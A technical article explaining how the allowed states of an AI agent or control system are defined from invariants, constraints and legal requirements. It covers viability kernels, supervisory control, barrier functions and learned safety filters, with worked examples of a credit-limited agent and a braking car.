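# Defining the allowed states of an AI system: invariants, constraints, law and closure under transitions

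## How the allowed set is defined and what closure means

An AI system that acts over time, such as a program that spends money on a user's behalf, passes through a sequence of states. Its allowed set is B = I ∩ C ∩ L, where I contains the states that satisfy the invariants (properties its engineers have proved), C those that satisfy the constraints (limits its operators have set), and L those that satisfy the legal requirements. B contains the states that belong to all three sets. It is also called the boundary set, although it is the whole region and not only its edge.

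A system can be in B now without being able to stay there, and whether it can stay is usually harder to determine. An agent may have broken no rule so far and still have only rule-breaking moves left, for instance when it must write a report but lacks the resources to do so. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, studies this problem under the names of safe sets, controlled invariance and viability kernels.

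No canonical text seems to define B in this three-part form. The definition combines older ideas. Invariants come from program verification, the largest set that a controller can maintain comes from control theory, and the treatment of rules as sets of permitted histories comes from both. Some 2026 work on AI agents comes close to individual parts of the definition.

### States, actions and transitions

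A state is a description of the system and the relevant part of its surroundings, complete enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. A transition is a step from one state to another, caused by the agent's action, the environment, or both. *Lecture 4 and 7*, course notes on distributed systems from the University of Washington, defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of initial states, and a list of the pairs (s, s′) such that the system can step from s to s′. A state is reachable if a sequence of these steps leads to it from an initial state.

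For an agent that chooses its actions, Post(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when it takes action a in state s. If the set has several members, chance or the environment determines which one occurs. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses this notation to examine what it takes for something to be an agent, and computes everything on small finite models.

A requirement is stated as a condition that is true or false of each state. Mitra (2026) points out in *Course Reader Principles of Safe Autonomy (ECE484)* that such a condition defines a subset of the states. I, C and L can therefore be treated as sets, and the states that satisfy all three are their intersection.

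### Invariants, constraints and legal requirements

An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every transition preserves, so it holds in every reachable state. Engineers prove it from the system's dynamics. In an example from the Washington notes, a robot starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid and can move one step north or one step southeast at a time. The problem is to determine whether it can ever enter a circle of radius 3 around the origin. A southeast step leaves x + y unchanged and a north step raises it by 1, so x + y ≥ 5 always holds. Every point in the circle has x + y < 5, so the robot can never enter it.

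The set of all points outside the circle also contains every state the robot can reach, but it fails the step-by-step test. A step north from (0, −4), which is outside the circle, leads to (0, −3), which is on it. The robot never reaches (0, −4), but a step-by-step proof can't use that fact. The University of Washington notes call both sets invariants, but only x + y ≥ 5 an inductive invariant. Mitra draws the same distinction with a model of a lane-keeping car. The car never leaves its lane, but a step-by-step proof of this also needs a condition on the car's heading. In the definition of B, "invariant" always means the inductive kind. The usual remedy for a set that fails the test is to add conditions, shrinking the set until no transition leads out of it.

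For an AI agent, the invariants concern permissions and accounts more than geometry. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models an agent's action, budget and obligation logic as a system with 273 reachable states and checks that five invariants hold in all of them. Two of these are that no tool call can fire without a token that authorises it and that the agent never creates its own authority to write. The checker comes with five deliberately broken models and finds a shortest counterexample for each, which is some evidence that the invariants are not trivially true. These results are still proofs about a model, and Mitra says bluntly that such a proof proves nothing about the real system and can only serve as evidence about it.

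A constraint is a condition that designers or operators impose and that the system could violate. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract requires that, at every instant, the agent has committed at most 2,000 euros including fees, has disclosed the passport only to the designated consulate, and has booked only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A travel agent does not inherently satisfy these clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the agent attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the call preserves the clauses whatever response comes back. A checking program runs the call only if the proof is correct. They prove that the clauses then hold throughout, even if the agent is hostile, provided that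 the checker works, the agent has no other way to reach the outside world, and the tool descriptions are accurate. So a constraint on the agent alone can become an invariant of the combined system of agent and checker.

CIF is a tool for computing controllers, documented by the open-source foundation Eclipse. In that documentation, *State requirement invariants* uses "invariant" for conditions that the user imposes and the tool enforces. In the vocabulary of B, these conditions are constraints.

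A legal requirement, meaning a condition drawn from law, may concern a state, an action, a history, or the conduct of the people responsible for the system. If a rule requires an agent to save a log before it stops, the fact that the agent has stopped doesn't show whether it complied. Adding the relevant part of the past to the state solves this, because "stopped with log" and "stopped without log" become different states, and L can include one and exclude the other. The travel contract does the same by recording in its state everyone to whom the agent has sent the passport. Deadlines similarly require a clock in the state. In Eclipse's tool, a user can write a requirement as a condition on states, as a ban on an event in certain states, or as a separate small automaton, and Eclipse treats all of these as restrictions on allowed behaviour. An automaton suits rules about order because its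 state can record what has happened so far. However, this can make the combined model large, since it may need a state for every pairing of a system state with an automaton state.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) shows how much of what people demand of a program can take this form. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could bring back into line. Staying in B forever is a safety property, because once an execution reaches a state outside B, no continuation can undo the violation. "First come, first served" is also a safety property. It is violated when a request is served while an earlier one is still waiting, and a single state reveals this only if it includes the queue and its order.

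A liveness property, such as "every request eventually receives service", can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. It therefore never fails at a particular moment, and no set of allowed states can express it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so B can express the safety part of what operators and lawmakers want. For example, B can express a duty to answer within thirty days if the state includes a clock, but not a duty to answer "at some point".

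### Three meanings of closure

People use the word "closed" for three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

In the strict sense, B is closed if no transition leaves it, whatever the agent does. That is, for every state s in B and every action a, Post(s, a) lies inside B. Control theorists call such a set positively invariant. Strict closure is appealing because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or competence, but it is rare. For example, the set "not overdrawn" is not closed if the agent can overspend from its bank account.

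A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the environment does. Formally, B is controlled invariant if for every s in B there is some action a such that Post(s, a) lies inside B. Because the condition now requires "some" action rather than "every" action, the guarantee depends on the agent, or something that supervises it, picking a right action each time. If B is not controlled invariant, a subset of it may be. The largest controlled invariant subset of B is called the viability kernel, K, and its members are viable states. The name comes from viability theory, which also covers continuous motion such as a car's.

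The probabilistic claim is that the system, under a given way of choosing actions, stays in B for N steps with probability at least p. Both N and p need to be stated. If the chance of staying in B is 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of staying there for 1,000 steps is only about 0.37, and over an unlimited run it falls to zero.

Controlled invariance and the probabilistic claim can differ widely. Tsiokos simulates an agent that moves around a ring, suffers random damage, and uses a limited budget for repairs. One experiment counts a state as safe if the agent is undamaged and has budget left, and varies the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the amount of budget each repair uses from 0 to 7. The size of the kernel ranges from 56 states to none. Every possible successor counts equally, however unlikely, so an action with a one-in-a-billion risk of damage does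 no more to qualify a state for K than an action certain to cause damage. Tsiokos concedes that this standard can be stricter than safety by expected value, and suggests that some fields may prefer a version that accounts for the size of the risk. For an AI agent on a network that sometimes fails, the strict standard could easily leave K empty.

### Moves that the agent does not control

The phrase "whatever the environment does" assumes a distinction between the agent's moves and everyone else's. The classic source for this distinction is supervisory control, a theory of systems that change by discrete events, such as factories and communication networks. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduces the question of whether a suitable controller exists to finding the largest controllable language inside a given "legal language". A language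 here is a set of sequences of events, and "legal" means only that the specification permits them.

Two years later, Ramadge and Wonham surveyed the theory in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. The supervisor chooses which controllable events to permit next based on what has happened so far. A set of permitted histories is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can physically follow a permitted history, the longer history is also permitted.

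Their best-known illustration puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is for one animal only, and the supervisor can shut all of them except one, through which the cat passes between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never share a room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. When the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, their positions break neither rule, but the supervisor can't stop the cat from walking into room 3. The supervisor therefore has to act before the animals reach that state. Whichever animal leaves its starting room first, the supervisor keeps the other shut in, and it lets the mouse enter only rooms from which the mouse can get back.

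The same asymmetry applies to software that computes such supervisors. Eclipse's tool may strengthen the condition under which a controllable event can occur. It may not do this for an uncontrollable event, and instead adds the restriction to the description of the states that the controlled system may occupy.

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) applies the division to autonomous systems, separating actions subject to governance from those that belong to the environment. It adds that the state in which a program checks an action may differ from the state in which the action runs. For example, an account may have enough money for a payment when the program checks it but not when the payment runs, because another charge has arrived in between. A model that leaves out the environment's actions during that interval will have too small a Post(s, a), and any guarantee computed from it will be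 too strong.

### Computing the viability kernel

On a finite set of states a short procedure finds K. It begins with K₀ = B. In each round it looks at every state that remains and deletes those with no action whose every possible successor lies in the current set:

Kₙ₊₁ = {s ∈ Kₙ : there is an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Kₙ}.

It repeats this until a round deletes nothing. Deleting one state can strand another that relied on it, which is why a single pass is not enough. (Every action has at least one successor. A system that has halted counts as stepping to the same state again.)

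The procedure stops because B is finite and every round except the last deletes at least one state. The resulting set is controlled invariant, since in the final round every remaining state had an action whose successors all lay in the set. It is also the largest controlled invariant subset of B. Let M be any such subset. M lies inside K₀. If M lies inside Kₙ, each state of M has an action whose successors all lie in M, and hence in Kₙ, so the round deletes no state of M. By induction, M lies inside every Kₙ, including the last.

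Mathematicians call the result a greatest fixed point because the deletion rule leaves it unchanged and it contains every other set that the rule leaves unchanged. Tsiokos uses this construction but limits the agent to actions it has the resources to take, and includes a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, of the general fixed-point theorem. The kernel can be empty even when B is not. In one of the paper's comparisons, the kernel has 64 states when the agent can repair itself and none when it cannot.

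A largest controlled invariant set exists because any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Each state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. Ramadge and Wonham prove the corresponding fact for controllable languages and compute the largest one by a similar iteration. If the models of the system and the specification have m and n states, the iteration settles within mn rounds. However, m grows exponentially with the number of components in the system, so in practice the number of states is the obstacle.

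### An agent with five credits

For example, suppose an agent has between 0 and 5 credits. In states R0 to R5 it is running, and the number is how many credits it has left. Running for another step costs 1 credit, so doing this at R0 overdraws the account. Stopping with a saved log costs 2 credits, and stopping without one is free. Once the agent has stopped, it stays stopped.

The constraint C forbids an overdraft. The legal requirement L requires a log when the system stops. The invariant I is that the ledger balances: credits spent and credits left add up to credits issued. Every transition preserves this balance, so I excludes no reachable state. The model has nine states. C removes "overdrawn" and L removes "stopped without log", which leaves seven states in B: R0 to R5 and "stopped with log".

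| State in B | Run | Stop with log | Stop without log | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | overdrawn | overdrawn | outside L | deleted in round 1 |
| R1 | R0 | overdrawn | outside L | deleted in round 2 |
| R2 | R1 | stopped with log | outside L | viable |
| R3, R4, R5 | one credit fewer | stopped with log | outside L | viable |
| Stopped with log | stays | stays | stays | viable |

The first round removes only R0. R1 stays because running leads to R0, which was still in the set when the round began. The second round removes R1 because none of its transitions now lead to a state in the set. In the third round, R2 stays because the system can still save its log and stop. Nothing is removed, so the procedure ends with five states.

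Without L, every state that is not overdrawn is viable, because an agent at R0 can stop. Adding L removes "stopped without log" from the viable states, along with R0 and R1, which are themselves lawful. An auditor who inspected the agent at R1 would find a positive balance, a correct ledger and no missing log, even though the agent would be one step from having no permitted move.

This matters for the design of a safety filter, or shield, a component that lets an agent's proposed action through only if the current state permits it. A filter that checks only whether the next state lies in B will let the agent move from R3 to R2, then to R1, then to R0, where it must refuse every action. A filter that checks whether the next state lies in K refuses the step from R2 to R1 and allows only one action, which is to save the log and stop. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*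 (2026) defines the admissible actions in a state as those that pass every hard policy rule and stay under a ceiling on risk, and leaves the agent free to choose among them. Its theorem that every admissible action obeys the rules follows directly from the definition, a point made in its proof. But the definition does not ensure that any admissible action exists, and at R0, with C and L as the policy rules, none does.

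### Combining requirements

Since B is an intersection, handling each requirement separately and combining the results would save work. Ramadge and Wonham note that checking two n-state specifications separately against an m-state system takes effort proportional to nm, while checking them combined takes effort proportional to n²m. Whether separate handling is valid depends on which meaning of closure is used.

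The intersection of closed sets is closed. Let P and Q be closed, let s belong to both, and take any transition from s to s′. Since both sets are closed, s′ is also in both, so it is in P ∩ Q. The same argument works for any number of sets.

The intersection of two controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant, as an example with three states shows. From x, action a leads to y and action b leads to z. Both y and z are absorbing, so the system stays in either one once it arrives. Let I = {x, y} and C = {x, z}. Each set is controlled invariant, since from x the agent can stay in I by choosing a or in C by choosing b. The intersection is {x}, and both actions lead out of it, so its kernel is empty. The agent can meet either requirement from x but not both, because they require different actions.

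In general, the kernel of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the kernels and may be smaller. It lies inside because the kernel of P ∩ Q is a controlled invariant subset of P, so it is contained in the largest such subset, which is the kernel of P. The same holds for Q. In the credits example, the kernel of the intersection is smaller because R0 and R1 are viable under C alone and under L alone but not under both together. An agent at R0 could stop without a log if only C applied, or go into debt to pay for one if only L applied.

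The three-state example uses the letter I loosely, since {x, y} is not strictly an invariant if action b leads out of it. A true invariant cannot cause this problem. Suppose I is closed and D is controlled invariant. In any state of I ∩ D, some action keeps the system in D, and that action also keeps it in I because every action does. The kernel of I ∩ C ∩ L is therefore the part of the kernel of C ∩ L that lies in I. Conflicts arise among the requirements that the agent has to work to satisfy, which in the definition of B are the constraints and the law.

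This result seems to contradict one in supervisory control, where the intersection of two controllable languages is also controllable if both are prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a permitted history is itself permitted. The two results are consistent because controllability requires only that uncontrollable events never lead outside the permitted histories, not that any further event occur. A supervisor that enforces both requirements disables a and b at x, and the system stays there without violating either requirement. Ramadge and Wonham address this problem separately by calling a supervisor nonblocking if every history it permits can be extended to a completed task. Two nonblocking supervisors can block when they work together. They avoid this exactly when the sets of completed tasks they allow are nonconflicting, meaning that whenever the two sets share a beginning, they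 also share a completed task with that beginning.

Whether a state is viable therefore often depends on whether the agent can do nothing. If x had a third action, "wait", that led back to x, then x would be viable. The travel contract lets the agent wait, because its three clauses concern what the agent has spent, sent and booked, and an agent that makes no further call breaks none of them. The agent may still fail at the job. For example, it could commit 1,900 euros to the first two nights and then find no acceptable hotel for the third with the money left. The contract would then expire, and the family would get back the fee it had deposited. The agent with five credits can't wait without using them up, since every step of running uses a credit and the only way to stop without using one is unlawful.

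## A car approaching an obstacle: computing the states that can stay safe

A car moving towards an obstacle can't wait either, because it keeps moving forward if the driver does nothing. Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and a the car's maximum braking. The obstacle stands still, the car never reverses, and a driver, human or automated, chooses the braking u at each moment, between 0 and a. The state is the pair (d, v). The only requirement is the constraint that the car must not run into the obstacle, so the allowed set B contains every state with d ≥ 0. The next case adds traffic law, which also restricts how a car may brake.

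### The stopping distance as a viability kernel

A car that brakes fully from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The viability kernel is

K = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)}.

Every state in K is viable because the car can brake fully. The distance d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) then both shrink by v metres per second, so the margin between them stays constant until the car stops, and it can then remain still. No other state is viable. If d is less than v²/(2a), the car collides even under full braking, and braking more gently leaves it faster at every later moment and so carries it at least as far.

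At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and with a = 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road, the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. Suppose it is 10 m from the obstacle, and a safety check tests only whether it will still be clear of the obstacle 0.1 seconds from now. The car will travel 2 m, leaving 8 m, so the check passes. But even if the car brakes fully right away, it hits the obstacle after 0.56 seconds at 15.5 m/s. If the check runs again every 0.1 seconds during the braking, it passes four more times and first fails when the car is 1 m from the obstacle and still moving at 16 m/s.

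Checking for collisions over the next T seconds is enough to keep the car safe only if T is at least the stopping time v/a. For a shorter horizon, the car can avoid a collision within T seconds exactly when d ≥ vT − aT²/2. At 20 m/s, this threshold is 1.96 m for a horizon of 0.1 seconds, 16 m for 1 second, 24 m for 2 seconds and 25 m for 2.5 seconds. Longer horizons leave the threshold at 25 m because the car can stop within 2.5 seconds. These thresholds are the continuous counterpart of the deletion rounds that compute K on a finite set of states.

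The kernel also depends on what the environment can do. If the road might be wet, limiting braking to 5 m/s², a guarantee that holds in every case has to use 5 rather than 8, which increases the braking distance from 25 m to 40 m. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car needs another 10 m.

### From Nagumo's condition to viability theory

The oldest result in this line of work concerns systems that nobody steers. Mitio Nagumo (1942), in *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen*, considered a point x that moves with velocity f(x), and gave a condition for it to stay in a closed set S. The condition applies only at the edge of S, where the velocity must point into the set or run along the edge. If S consists of the states where a smooth function h is at least zero, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge, the condition is

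∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

When each starting point has only one trajectory, this condition is necessary and sufficient. Bony and Brezis proved closely related theorems around 1970, and Franco Blanchini's survey *Set Invariance in Control* (1999) treats Nagumo's theorem as central to control engineering.

At the edge of the car's allowed set, d = 0, the distance changes at the rate −v, so the state leaves the set if the car is moving. Braking makes no difference at that instant, because it changes the speed and not the position. The edge of K, the curve d = v²/(2a), passes the test as long as the car brakes fully, because the state then moves along the curve until the car stops.

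In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (1972), Dimitri Bertsekas extended the problem to uncertain systems with feedback, meaning control that responds to the current state. He studied when feedback can keep such a system in a given region for ever. He showed that, under a compactness condition, the states that can stay for ever can be found by computing those that can stay for n steps and letting n grow. In simple cases, the condition means that the relevant sets are closed and bounded. Without it, the method can include states that cannot stay for ever. For example, suppose an agent must pick a whole number and will fail after that many steps. It can survive any given number of steps by picking a larger number, but it cannot survive for ever. The method works for the car because its braking ranges over the closed interval from 0 to a. For linear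 systems that feedback can stabilise, Bertsekas also showed how to find ellipsoidal regions in which a simple control law keeps the state.

Jean-Pierre Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) extends Nagumo's condition from a single velocity to a set of possible velocities. Under some regularity conditions, a system can stay in a closed set exactly when, at every point of the set, at least one available velocity points inward or along the edge. The theory's regulation map assigns to each viable state the controls that keep it viable. For the car, this map allows any braking, at least for a moment, while d exceeds v²/(2a). When d equals v²/(2a), it allows only u = a.

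De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, describe the edge of such a kernel geometrically. They start with a case much like the car, in which a particle moves towards a wall while a force of limited strength acts on it. Only an infinite force could turn the particle at the wall, so it needs a buffer zone, whose thickness depends on its position and velocity. They look for the exact limit because adding an artificial repelling force near the wall would also rule out harmless motions. They prove that part of the kernel's edge may lie on the constraint itself, while the rest is a "barrier" inside the allowed region, and that trajectories along the barrier meet the constraint tangentially. For the car, the barrier is the curve d = v²/(2a), which meets d = 0 only where the speed is zero. The barrier is also semipermeable, meaning that a trajectory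 can cross it out of the kernel but can't cross back without first violating a constraint, so a driver who brakes too late will hit the obstacle however well they brake afterwards.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state instead of a yes or no. It grew out of Rufus Isaacs's theory of differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) developed an influential version for computing reachable sets, and *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current form. Let g(x) be positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The value V(τ, x) is the lowest level g will reach in the next τ seconds, starting from x, if the controller tries to raise that minimum and the environment tries to lower it. If V(τ, x) ≤ 0, the environment can force a failure from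 x within τ seconds.

For the car, g is the distance d. V then equals d − vτ + aτ²/2 until τ reaches the stopping time, and d − v²/(2a) from then on. At 10 m and 20 m/s it starts at 10, falls to 8.04 for a horizon of a tenth of a second, and reaches −15 at two and a half seconds. The car is 15 m short of the distance it needs. (The convention V ≤ 0 counts the edge of the car's kernel as unsafe, because it treats touching the obstacle as a failure.)

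In general no formula for V is available, and one has to solve the equation

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

H is the rate at which V would change as the system moves under the controller's best action and the worst disturbance. In the equation, V never exceeds the present margin g, because the horizon includes the present. Where V is below g, lengthening the horizon changes V at the rate H. For the car, once the horizon exceeds the stopping time, full braking makes H zero and V stops changing.

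### Why distance fails as a barrier function

Control barrier functions turn Nagumo's condition into a rule that a computer can apply many times a second. Ames and colleagues surveyed them in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). Let S be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in S, some permitted control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. On the edge of S, where h = 0, this is Nagumo's condition with a choice of control. Inside S it lets h fall, but more and more slowly as h nears zero.

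Choosing h = d does not work for the car. The derivative of d is −v, which does not contain the braking u, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d). This depends only on the present state, and no choice of control can affect it at that moment. At d = 0 it fails for every moving car, whatever α is. Braking first appears in the second derivative of d, so engineers say that d has relative degree two.

The function h = d − v²/(2a) works. Its derivative is −v + vu/a, which full braking makes zero, so the condition holds at every state in K. With α(h) = γh, it requires

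u ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

At 20 m/s with γ = 1 per second, the condition requires no braking at 45 m, 4 m/s² at 35 m, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. A safety filter that enforces the condition applies the permitted braking closest to what the driver asked for. If the driver asks for none at 35 m, the car brakes at 4 m/s². With γ = 4 per second, the filter first intervenes at 30 m and then brakes more abruptly.

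This choice of h requires knowing the kernel, since h is the margin by which a state lies inside it. When the kernel is unknown, a common method is to apply the barrier condition twice. For the car, starting from h = d gives the condition v ≤ γd, and the braking is then chosen to maintain that condition. When v = γd, the car must brake at γv or more. With 8 m/s² available and a top speed of 20 m/s, γ can be at most 0.4. The method is safe, but even with γ = 0.4 the car must stay at least 50 m away at 20 m/s, twice the distance it needs to stop.

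### A truck behind the car

Now suppose a truck is 10 m behind the car, also travelling at 20 m/s but able to brake at only 2.5 m/s², and the obstacle is 60 m ahead of the car. The allowed set has two constraints: the car must not hit the obstacle, and the truck must not hit the car. The truck needs 400/5 = 80 m to stop, so even if it starts braking at once, it will stop at least 70 m ahead of the car's present position, but the car has to stop within 60 m.

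The car can meet either constraint alone, but not both. With no truck, it could stop in 25 of its 60 m. With no obstacle, it could drive on or brake steadily at up to 2.86 m/s², and a truck that brakes at once would never hit it. With both present, the car must stay short of the 60 m mark without being hit, so the truck behind it must also stop before that mark, which it can't do. This is true for every pattern of braking. The earlier three-state example had the same conflict without the motion, because meeting each requirement took a different action.

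A car that brakes at 3.33 m/s², just enough to stop at the obstacle, breaks neither constraint until the truck hits it after 4.9 seconds at a relative speed of 4.1 m/s. If the car brakes fully, the truck hits it after 1.9 seconds at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s. The kernel excludes both, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as how severe the collision would be.

If the obstacle were 70 m ahead, the car could brake at 2.86 m/s² and satisfy both constraints. In the joint kernel, the car's distance from the obstacle plus the gap to the truck must be at least the truck's stopping distance. Neither separate kernel has this condition.

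A filter with one valid barrier function for each constraint may also find an acceptable action at the start. But at some later point no acceptable action will remain, because if the filter always found one, both constraints would hold forever, which is impossible here.

### Many limits in a self-driving laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies barrier functions to self-driving laboratories, where an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. The state includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and the progress of the procedure. Each limit j has its own function hⱼ, and the safe set S is the set of states where every hⱼ ≥ 0. For each control the AI system proposes, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest control that satisfies the barrier conditions of all the limits.

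The definition of a barrier function in *Safe-SDL* requires only that, for each limit taken separately, some control satisfies that limit's condition. The optimisation needs a single control at each state in S that satisfies all the conditions together, and *Safe-SDL* does not prove that one always exists. It assumes that the controls have enough influence on the quantities that matter for safety, and it says that α must suit what the actuators can deliver, but neither of these ensures that the conditions are compatible with each other.

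The intersection S is therefore an allowed set and may be larger than its kernel. *Safe-SDL* obscures this difference when it describes its safety envelope as the region that the system is guaranteed not to leave "under all permissible control actions". This description implies strict closure, whereas barrier functions are meant to ensure only controlled invariance.

De Doná and Lévine build compatibility into their definition by counting a state as admissible only if a single control over time satisfies every constraint for ever. Where their kernel's edge lies on the constraints, they require one control that keeps every constraint active at that point from getting worse. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) encounter the problem in practice in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method corrects a controller after a failed safety proof and derives a separate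 constraint from each failure. Because two of these constraints may require different actions in the same region of states, the method then looks for a controller that satisfies all of them and resumes the search if there is none.

*Safe-SDL* has other layers of protection that might catch a conflict. Before a robot acts, the system simulates the whole operation and checks it against the limits. In one illustration, a planner proposes injecting a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The simulation extends much further ahead than a tenth of a second, but it covers only the proposed operation, which can end inside S with no acceptable next step. The protocol also aborts when something fails, but this helps only if stopping is safe, and a half-finished reaction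 that gives off heat may need active cooling.

### What a kernel costs to compute

The car has a two-dimensional state, so a grid with 100 points in each dimension has 10,000 cells. A three-dimensional grid has a million cells, and a six-dimensional grid has 10¹². Storing one four-byte number for each cell of the six-dimensional grid takes four terabytes, and every round of the computation has to visit every cell. Two cars that can steer freely already have eight dimensions, because each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed.

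A problem's geometry sometimes reduces the number of dimensions needed to solve it. Givens and colleagues study two aircraft, one trying to avoid a collision and the other trying to cause it. The full state has six dimensions, but only the relative position and heading matter, so a three-dimensional grid with 81 points per side gives reference values for both versions of the problem. They had no reference solution for a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles or for a thirteen-dimensional quadrotor. Kresse and colleagues point out that for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always compute the exact set of states that can stay safe.

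Engineers therefore approximate K. An inner approximation lies inside K, so every state in it is viable, although it may leave out many other viable states, as the 50 m rule does. A filter needs an inner approximation, because an outer one contains all of K and may also contain doomed states, as the check that looks a tenth of a second ahead does. Engineers can still use an outer approximation to prove that a task is hopeless, since a starting state outside it can't be viable. Stopping the deletion procedure early gives an outer approximation, so a filter built from the result may allow doomed states.

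An inner approximation need not itself be controlled invariant. For example, all states with d ≥ 30 m and v ≤ 20 m/s are viable with the car's brakes, but a car at 30 m moving at 20 m/s has to come closer than 30 m to stop. If a filter allowed only actions that keep the car in this set, no action would be allowed from that state. Using the set therefore also requires knowing a safe manoeuvre that leads out of it, in this case full braking.

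For linear systems, Blanchini's survey discusses two convenient families of shapes, ellipsoids and polyhedra. Ellipsoids take few numbers to describe but can be much smaller than the kernel. Polyhedra can approximate the kernel more closely but may need a very large number of faces.

### Learned kernels and the guarantee they lose

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as closely as possible at randomly chosen states and times. This avoids storing 10¹² grid cells, but *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach uses data inefficiently and struggles with complicated dynamics in many dimensions. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reviews DeepReach and several other learning methods and concludes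 that they produce only approximately invariant sets, without formal guarantees.

Givens and colleagues trace part of the danger to the training objective. It penalises overestimates and underestimates of V equally, although an overestimate can make an unsafe state look safe, while an underestimate only makes the system more cautious. Their method, ConDR, makes three changes. It structures the network's output so that V never exceeds the present margin g. It trains the network to push the remaining error to the safe side by a chosen margin ε. It also adds a term that prevents the trivial solution of declaring every state unsafe, which happened when they left that term out of a simpler version. They prove that an exact solution of this shifted problem would classify every unsafe state as unsafe and lie within ετ of the true value.

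On the six-dimensional aircraft problem, ConDR classified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a safety filter, with 400 starting states for each training run. The table gives the share of runs from these states that ended in a collision.

| Problem | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3 dimensions, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
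| Aircraft, 3 dimensions, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft, 6 dimensions, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Aircraft, 6 dimensions, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 dimensions | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the four aircraft tests, the reference solution confirmed that every starting state was safe. A filter with the exact kernel would therefore have prevented every collision in these tests, apart from errors from acting in discrete time steps. The 7.8% that remain against the learned adversary show how far a filter can fall short even when its network seldom misclassifies a state. For the last two problems, nobody knows which starting states were viable, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. All these results use a fixed horizon of one time unit, whereas the kernel K covers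 all future time.

A trained network can serve as a certificate only if its error is bounded at every state. Givens and colleagues could only sample 200,000 random pairs of state and time, which gave them a bound that, with 99.9% confidence, holds on 99% of the sampled region. The other 1% could lie anywhere, including on an aircraft's path. The margin ε can also absorb errors in the model of the dynamics. When they made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, collision rates stayed roughly level until the mismatch reached about ε, and then rose.

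ConDR needs a model of the dynamics, whereas the method Wang and Zhang (2026) present in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* works from a fixed record of past transitions. It imitates the deletion procedure. Each round labels a recorded transition as positive if it breaks no rule and leads to a state that survived the previous round, and trains a network to recognise states that have such transitions. Wang and Zhang prove that the exact procedure converges to the viability kernel under compactness and continuity conditions similar to those of Bertsekas.

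The test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can avoid a round obstacle only by steering. The method learned a safe set from 200,000 recorded transitions, and a separate grid computation provided the reference set. The two sets overlapped by 99.34%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The method accepted 0.42% of the non-viable states and rejected 0.62% of the viable ones. A rival method, FISOR, accepted no non-viable states but rejected 5.52% of the viable ones. Another rival, FVI, which uses the known dynamics, accepted only 0.21% of the non-viable states but took about 50 minutes to train, against 46 seconds for the tested method.

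Wang and Zhang also prove that their learned set contains no doomed states in the limit, but only under strong conditions. Transitions must be deterministic, and the estimation error must stay below a threshold at every state the method still retains. The measured 0.42% suggests that these conditions held only approximately, even for a car with three state variables. To retain every viable state, the method also needs data in which safe continuations are common enough, so the learned set may omit states that are safe only through a manoeuvre nobody recorded.

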